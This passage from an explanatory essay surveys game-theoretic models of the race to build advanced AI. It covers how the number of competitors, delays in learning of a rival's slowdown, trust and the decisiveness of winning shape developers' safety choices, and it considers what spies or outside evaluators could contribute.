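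More competitors also usually make the race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with the same values, five teams that know nothing choose a safety of only 0.32. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if anyone succeeds. A government that spied on one foreign laboratory might learn little about such a race, because the number of competitors could matter more than any one competitor's progress.

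### Seeing a rival hold back

Information has a different use if developers can slow down in response to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster continues as long as either firm is advancing, and each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped.

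If the news travels too slowly, neither firm gains by stopping first, because its rival will keep going for too long. Both may race until disaster strikes. In one example, this can happen if the average delay is more than 15 years, if we read the discount rate as 10 percent a year. With faster news, both eventually stop. Detection does not have to be very good in this example, partly because the technology is so dangerous that each firm badly wants the other to stop.

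The result changes if each firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. The firms could agree to stop on the same day, but if news of a stop travels fast, each is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. When each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent, an agreement to stop at once can work if the news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the firms always race until disaster. If it takes less than seven months, a firm does better by stopping first and waiting for its rival to follow.

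As monitoring improves, it can therefore destroy cooperation before restoring it. Fudenberg and Koh call the level of trust at which this happens intermediate because it lies between two thresholds, but both are low in their example. The problem arises only if each firm thinks its rival is between about 7 and 12 percent likely to be rational. With more trust than that, faster news does no harm.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down without stopping for good. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster is possible only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. Both firms would often prefer to keep pace with safety research, but each sees the other's models only after a lag, when the rival deploys them. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the lag and keeps it even if its rival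 then starts to race.

The next table applies their formula to an example in which safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the discount rate is 25 percent a year. A year of work at top speed raises a firm's profits by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by 26 percent.

| Yearly rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pace with safety |
|---|---|
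| Below 10% | None |
| 12% | 0.9 years |
| 15% | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 5.9 years |
| 25% or more | Any |

Firms race if the danger is small and hold back if it is very large, no matter how well they can see each other's progress. Information makes a difference only when the danger is in between. For example, at a disaster rate of 12 percent, cooperation fails with an information lag of two years but would be possible if the lag were cut to ten months.

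Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal models. They also think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, spies could do some of this tracking without the rival's consent. But spies would deter a secret acceleration only if the rival expected them to notice it, and an evaluator that both sides know about is more likely to create that expectation.

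In these models, a spy should also look for different information. In a single race, finding that a rival is equally strong reduces safety. When firms can respond to each other, it matters more whether the rival has sped up, and evidence that it hasn't sped up gives a firm a reason to keep holding back.

### How decisive is the AI race?

Nobody seems to have measured decisiveness for AI. Modellers choose a value or leave it open, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does with its technological uncertainty parameter, which works as the inverse of m. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how confident developers are about the remaining steps. They warned that hype could make states cut safety for no reason, because they expected decisiveness to be low for AI, citing experts who thought transformative systems were decades away. That forecast looks out of date now that AI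 is speeding up research at a leading laboratory.

Recent evidence is mixed. Developers can forecast some training results more precisely than before, which suggests that effort turns into progress fairly predictably. But the startup Magic's cheap training run suggests that a laboratory with far less computing power can sometimes catch up by using a better method.

It is also unclear whether anyone can win this race permanently. If rivals can copy an advance within months, coming second does little lasting harm, and enmity in the model's sense is low even between hostile states. If the first developer to automate AI research could keep its lead permanently, enmity would be high. States act on what they believe about how long a lead would last, so a spy's report that a rival expects to win permanently could make a race more dangerous even if the rival is wrong.
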